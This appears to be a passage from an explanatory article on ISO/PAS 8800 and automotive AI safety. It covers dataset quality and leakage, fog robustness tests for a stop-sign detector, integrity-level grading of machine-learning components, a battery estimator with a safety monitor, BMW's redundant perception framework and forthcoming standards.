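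This problem, called leakage, affects well-known datasets. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues cite research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training and test data often show the same places. Map-building models performed significantly worse when the researchers separated the training and test data by location. Developers can counter leakage by separating data this way or by using software to search for near-identical images.

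Some of the paper's own dataset tests are much weaker. One requires at least 10,000 images, all of them labelled. This is a useful check on the labelling process, but a dataset would pass even if every image showed a sunny afternoon.

### German images for a British car

Hawkins uses four criteria instead of the nine properties: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The team has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of traffic sign. It sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing and checks the data against five requirements:

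| Criterion | Requirement | What the team did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera | Compared the two cameras: similar performance, same resolution | Whether the cameras have the same height and angle |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed images of signs not used in the UK | UK signs that the German images lack |
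| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if part is hidden | Trained the labellers and checked random samples | How many errors the checks found |
| Balance | Equal numbers of images for each UK sign | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs | The model can't tell the merged signs apart |
| Completeness | Images for each viable combination of conditions | Found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images | Whether synthetic images resemble real ones |

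These checks support the assurance argument's claim that the data is good enough to train a model that meets its requirements, though some support it better than others. Removing German signs is easy to verify, but it doesn't make the remaining images representative of British roads. British traffic drives on the left, so signs often appear on the other side of the image and against different backgrounds. The example also doesn't explain how the team chose its 20% for internal testing, so leakage between the training and test data is possible.

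Completeness is the most demanding criterion. The robustness requirement lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The average class has only about 1,200 images. Some combinations aren't viable, but the team would still need far more images, or an argument that some combinations don't need their own images. Hawkins's table of how the conditions are distributed lists only rain, fog and glare.

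The team makes synthetic images using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, then inspects random samples. Inspection can show that the images look realistic to a person, but that is not enough if the model responds to something else in them.

Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, report that most methods for creating artificial rain focus on streaks and leave out puddles and reflections. They cite evidence that surface effects such as puddles harm image analysis more than streaks alone. One generative method they tested produced wet surfaces but sometimes put puddles outside the road. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) shows another flaw in rain drawn over existing pictures, which keep their original direct sunlight and sharp shadows.

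A wet road might reflect a sign or the red lights of other cars and cause a false detection by a stop-sign detector. A team that tests only with artificial rain streaks would miss these errors. The obvious check is to compare the model's errors on synthetic rain with its errors on a smaller set of real rainy images, but the example doesn't describe this comparison.

### Choosing and testing the model

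The team starts from a neural network developed for an autonomous truck and trains many candidates. It discards those that fail the requirements on the internal test data. It then considers how misses and false alarms would each affect the car, and picks the remaining candidate with the best trade-off between them. Choosing this way partly makes up for the weakness of the composite score. The team records its reasons in a development log as evidence for the argument.

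Under clause 12, developers must test the AI components that can run on their own, and then the integrated AI system. Each component test needs a pass/fail criterion. Developers choose tests by combining methods from ISO 26262, such as testing values on either side of a limit and using experience to guess where errors will occur. Skoglund and colleagues recommend adding methods designed for AI, such as disturbing the inputs or using the model's gradients to search for images it gets wrong.

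A pass/fail criterion also has to allow for chance. *The missing link* gives a formula for the margin of error, which depends on the number of test frames. If a model misses the sign in 50 of 1,000 frames, its measured miss rate is 5%, but at 99% confidence the true rate could be as high as 6.8%. To be confident at that level that the true rate is no more than 5%, developers would need a result of no more than about 35 misses in 1,000 frames. These figures assume that the frames are independent, but frames from the same approach to a sign are not.

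In Hawkins's example, people who had no part in developing the model create the verification data, so the tests are less likely to miss cases the developers overlooked. These people include extra images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations that are hard for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. When they can't get real images, they alter existing ones.

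Fog is a particular concern because of the car's sensors. The team wants to show that the model is no worse at spotting stop signs in fog than a competent human driver. It uses a method from *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) that blends each image with a uniform fog colour. At a haze level of 0 the image is unchanged, at 0.5 it is half image and half fog colour, and at 1 it is all fog colour. The selected model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

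This result supports only the claim that the model meets the robustness requirement for artificial haze up to 0.5. It doesn't show how the model compares with a human driver, because the example has no figures for human performance. It also doesn't show that the model passes in "high" fog, because nobody has defined "high" as a haze level.

A rough calculation, also not in the example, suggests that a haze level of 0.5 may not represent very thick fog. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If it removes the same share of light with every metre, a haze level of 0.5 on a sign 80 metres away corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the haze level at 80 metres would be about 0.9. The sign would come within the tested range only when the car was about 23 metres away, and the team would have to report this limit to the vehicle's engineers.

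It is also unclear which model produced the haze result. Hawkins calls the model "Model 3b" and describes an object detector. Paterson and colleagues also have a model 3B, but theirs is a classifier that reads speed-limit signs in 32-by-32-pixel images and doesn't have to find them in a street scene. Hawkins doesn't explain how the two are related, so the result is better evidence of how to run such a test than of how well a real detector would perform.

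In the earlier experiment, the classifier with the best accuracy on clear images, 98.8%, was less accurate than model 3B once the haze level exceeded about 0.7, which shows why the test is worth running. Paterson and colleagues also used formal verification, which can prove that a model will classify a given image correctly at every haze level up to a limit. They did this only for their two smallest models, on 30 images, so most evidence for larger models still has to come from testing.

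The worked example ends with the component tests, before integration and validation in the vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues suggest virtual tests for situations that are rare or hard to reproduce, if developers validate the simulation and compare it with real data. Engineers could simulate thousands of foggy approaches to a stop sign, repeat a few of them on a test track, and check whether consecutive misses last long enough to make the car brake too late.

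## Does ISO/PAS 8800 grade machine-learning components by integrity level?

ISO/PAS 8800 apparently does not grade machine-learning components by integrity level. Under ISO 26262, a safety requirement with a higher automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) calls for more rigorous development methods. ISO/PAS 8800 does not distinguish between methods for implementing AI in this way, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first "eyes-off" driving system.

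This is the clearest public statement on the question, but it may describe a draft, because one of the paper's footnotes numbers the clauses on design, data and testing one lower than the published specification does. The published table of contents is consistent with the statement, as none of its headings mentions ASILs or integrity levels.

### What happens to an ASIL

Engineers set automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) in the vehicle-level hazard analysis, which is outside ISO/PAS 8800, before they assign any requirements to the AI system. In BMW's example, every requirement in the design, including those on the neural networks that track objects, inherits ASIL B from a vehicle-level requirement to avoid a collision.

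An AI team can therefore receive a requirement marked ASIL B. The team can look up the matching methods in ISO 26262 for the chip that runs the model and the conventional software around it. For the model itself, public sources don't show whether the rating changes what the team has to do. It is also unclear whether the rating still applies after the team refines a requirement such as "avoid pedestrians" into detection rates and position errors.

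Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 is about seven pages long and covers the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. It may discuss ASILs, but ISO labels the annex "informative", so any grading scheme in it would not be mandatory.

ISO also chose not to build the specification around the classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions across all industries. That report classifies AI by usage level, which depends on the task the AI performs, and by technology class, which depends on how complex the problem is and how far existing standards can be used to show that the technology is safe. Existing standards are enough to show that Class I technology is safe.

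ISO/PAS 8800 states in its introduction that using AI for a vehicle function or as a safety mechanism corresponds to usage levels A1, A2 and C in this scheme. However, it "does not explicitly call out" the levels and classes.

The technology classes could not have replaced ASILs, because they describe the technology and its task, while an ASIL reflects how dangerous a failure would be. A pedestrian detector could fall into the same class in a slow shuttle and a fast car, but need a higher ASIL in the car.

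### Why methods are hard to grade

Engineers have no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains that the industry relies instead on methods that worked in past projects. Standards list these methods and call for more of them as the risk rises. At ASIL D, for example, ISO 26262 highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

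Tests like this check for mistakes in code. They reveal little about a neural network, because the behaviour that matters comes from its weights. The code performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a single image can exercise nearly all of it. No known set of training methods guarantees, say, fewer than one miss in a million. A standard could require more varied data for ASIL D than for ASIL B, but there would be no evidence that the extra data reduces the risk to the right level.

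ISO 26262 also expects developers to fix every error they find, which is impractical for perception. Suppose a car must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. Intensive testing will always find cases where the system fails, and better training makes those cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

An alternative is to grade a component by its measured error rate. IEC 61508, a general industrial standard for functional safety, links its four integrity levels to ranges of failure rates. The lowest level covers rates from one failure in 100,000 hours to one in a million hours, and the highest covers rates from one in 100 million hours to one in a billion.

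Measuring such low rates takes a lot of driving. Suppose a system must fail less than once in 10,000 hours. If failures occurred at random at exactly that rate, the chance of driving *T* hours without one would be *e* to the power of −*T*/10,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, engineers need this chance to be no more than 5%. That gives *T* = 10,000 × ln 20, or about 30,000 failure-free hours. A single failure during the test would raise the total needed to about 47,000 hours.

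A fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day could cover 30,000 hours in a month, but it would need about 820 years to show a rate of fewer than one failure in 100 million hours. The test driving would also have to resemble customers' driving, and engineers could not simply apply the result to a retrained model.

ISO 26262 sets numerical limits for random hardware failures, which depend on the ASIL. Engineers take failure rates for individual parts from databases and experience, then use methods such as fault tree analysis to estimate how often the whole system will fail. These limits apply to failures of the electronics and set no target for the model's errors, so a chip can meet the ASIL D limit even if the model running on it fails to detect deer.

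### A battery estimator under two standards

Engineers can work around the problem by assigning the most demanding safety requirements to a component that doesn't use AI. In their study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, Skoglund and colleagues add a simpler non-AI component, called a monitor or "safety cage", that checks voltage and temperature and can block the model's estimate to prevent thermal runaway. Engineers can develop the monitor to a high integrity level with established methods.

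This relieves the AI of all safety requirements only if the monitor can catch every dangerous failure. To see what the monitor might miss, Skoglund and colleagues start with the typical sensor failures listed in ISO 26262, since the estimator in effect works as a sensor. Its output could be out of range, offset from the true value, stuck at a plausible value or oscillating. They assign each safety measure in the standard's list to either the monitor or the AI component.

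The AI component needs online monitoring for stuck or oscillating signals, tests that compare its output with expected values, and checks that it responds properly to invalid sensor data. These measures follow ISO/PAS 8800, while the separate monitor component follows ISO 26262. Skoglund and colleagues assign no ASIL to either component, so their study shows how the work could be divided between the two standards but not how an ASIL would carry over from one to the other.

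They also tested how an existing estimator responds to corrupted inputs. The estimator was a recurrent neural network, which processes data in sequence, and it based each estimate on the previous 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature. Its training data covered only six discharge cycles. In each experiment, the researchers held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge, then compared the estimates with those from clean data.

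Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors, followed by faults in current and then temperature. The effect also depended on the state of the battery. A fault in one bit of the voltage signal mattered only below about 44% charge, because above that level the bit already had the value the fault gave it. The size of the input error did not reliably predict the size of the output error. For example, holding bits at 0 distorted the temperature data most but changed the model's estimates least.

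The experiment shows that a common sensor fault can cause large errors in the model's estimates, so detecting it matters. It doesn't show whether the estimator is safe enough, because Skoglund and colleagues set no pass/fail limit and left testing the monitor for later. They also didn't separate overestimates from underestimates, although the most severe hazard they identify, gas escaping from the battery into the cabin, is linked to underestimating the charge. The monitor also reads voltage and temperature, so a fault in a shared sensor could cause errors in both components.

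### Who turns acceptable risk into a target?

In driver assistance, the driver can play much the same role as the battery's monitor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a lane-keeping feature. Even a driver with both hands on the wheel cannot control a violent steering movement, so preventing one requires ASIL D. But engineers can do this with a simple steering limit, which needs no complex perception. The driver can usually correct a gentler drift out of the lane, so preventing that needs no ASIL. The engineers might then accept one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, a rate they can check by driving.

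BMW's system operates at Level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver need not watch the road. It works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver is a much weaker safeguard at this level, so safety depends more on perception. The paper mainly criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for relying on the two older standards to supply the AI's target error rates, which they don't do for Level 3 systems. ISO 26262 is hard to apply to components that sometimes err without being faulty, and ISO 21448 is vague about how to convert the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for a component.

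To fill this gap, the framework starts from accident statistics. BMW's system should injure and kill fewer people per hour than human drivers, with a safety margin. Engineers divide the total risk this allows among hazardous scenarios and work out how often the system may fail in each.

In one example, with numbers chosen for illustration, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between lanes. The automated car has to react in time. The calculation goes as follows:

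1. The scenario occurs once every 50 hours of driving.
2. If the system doesn't react, a collision is certain, and one collision in ten is fatal.
3. Without a working safety system, this would cause a death every 500 hours.
4. The engineers allow one death in a billion hours for this scenario, so the system may fail in at most one encounter in 2 million.

Under ISO 26262, the event is rated S3 for severity, E2 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which makes it ASIL B, the second-lowest grade. Yet one failure in 2 million encounters, at one encounter every 50 hours, is one failure in 100 million hours, which is on the border between the two highest levels of the IEC 61508 scale. The scales aren't equivalent, but an AI team that knew only the ASIL B rating would have little idea how often its model is allowed to fail.

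The team also couldn't test for the number directly. The paper estimates that this would take about 2 million encounters without a failure, or around 100 million hours of ordinary driving. That estimate is an average; 95% confidence would require about 6 million encounters. Staging that many encounters on a test track isn't realistic either.

BMW's solution is redundancy. Radar, camera and lidar each feed a separate channel, with neural networks trained on independent datasets. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three channels call for one. If each channel fails with a small probability *p* and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3*p*². To meet the limit of one in 2 million, each channel may fail about once in 2,450 encounters. By the paper's estimation method, about 2,450 failure-free encounters would be enough to show that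 a channel meets this rate, instead of 2 million.

The saving depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If spray or glare defeated two channels at once in one encounter in 100,000, the system would fail at least 20 times as often as the limit allows, however good the channels were otherwise. The framework therefore includes an analysis of shared weaknesses. Engineers model how weather, traffic and other conditions affect each channel, simulate many versions of the scenario, and investigate which uncertainties contribute most to the risk. They record how late a channel detects an obstacle as well as whether it does, since a late detection can still reduce the speed of a crash.

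Redundancy doesn't lower the ASIL of the neural networks, however. ISO 26262 allows a lower ASIL for redundant channels only if each channel can meet the original safety requirement by itself. A perception channel that sometimes misses obstacles can't, so all three stay at ASIL B. In practice, the safety requirements for the networks come mostly from the numerical target, while those for the hardware and conventional software around them come mostly from the ASIL.

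BMW used the framework for the development and regulatory approval of a real product. But its writers include BMW staff, and the simplified examples don't show how well the actual system performs.

### The case for leaving it to each project

ISO uses a project-specific assurance argument because general targets are difficult to set. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) defend this choice in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*. They prefer an approach built around claims and evidence to a "patch-like" accommodation of AI within the conventional approach, because machine-learning models lack the specified requirements on which conventional standards rely. They recommend ISO/PAS 8800 as an interim solution for aerospace and also see uses for it in rail and nuclear power.

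Joyce and colleagues work at Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, and their slides do not compare projects that used the two approaches. But the examples above support their view to some extent. The battery estimator relies on a monitor and BMW's system relies on voting between sensors, so a single table of methods for each ASIL would probably suit neither well.

A project-specific argument can still contain numbers, and clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 has a short subclause on designing metrics and thresholds. A company could use BMW's method to derive its targets and include the calculation in its argument. If BMW's paper is right, the specification has no procedure for deriving such targets.

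### The next standards

ISO is already working to replace and add to ISO/PAS 8800, which it marked for revision on 10 February 2026. Its catalogue shows that it has abandoned two preliminary projects for a multi-part PAS. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards instead. ISO 8800-1 will define the vocabulary and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements and define the lifecycle.

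Part 2 will apply to any AI technology, and later parts can refine its requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. If ISO decides to recommend training or testing methods by ASIL, it seems more likely to do so in a later part than in Part 2. It is too early to tell from the two registered projects whether ISO will recommend them.

The working group on AI safety also began two technical reports on 2 June 2026. TR 25016 will apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. TR 25026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, is more relevant to grading, because engineers would need agreed ways to measure AI errors before they could set common limits. Technical reports give information and guidance, so neither will contain binding requirements.

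*China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state media report in German, describes another project to develop an international standard for AI safety in cars. The project leaders are from China and the United States, and experts from Germany, France, Japan and elsewhere are also taking part. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says the main aim is to establish quantitative indicators and measures to control risk. Li says that an autonomous car may fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours, and that engineers must divide this allowance between AI subsystems in different scenarios.

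The report gives no ISO number, so it isn't clear whether the project belongs to the 8800 series. The project's subject overlaps with that of TR 25026, but the report describes a standard, and TR 25026 is a technical report.

A standard like this could supply the procedure that BMW's engineers found missing, but much would depend on how the standard defined a failure. In BMW's illustrative statistics, human drivers cause a severe or fatal injury about once in 6.7 million hours. A car that failed once in 10,000 hours would match them only if at most one in about 670 failures caused such an injury. Dividing the permitted failure rate among subsystems would also make testing harder. If ten subsystems shared it equally, each could fail only once in 100,000 hours, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 failure-free hours per subsystem.
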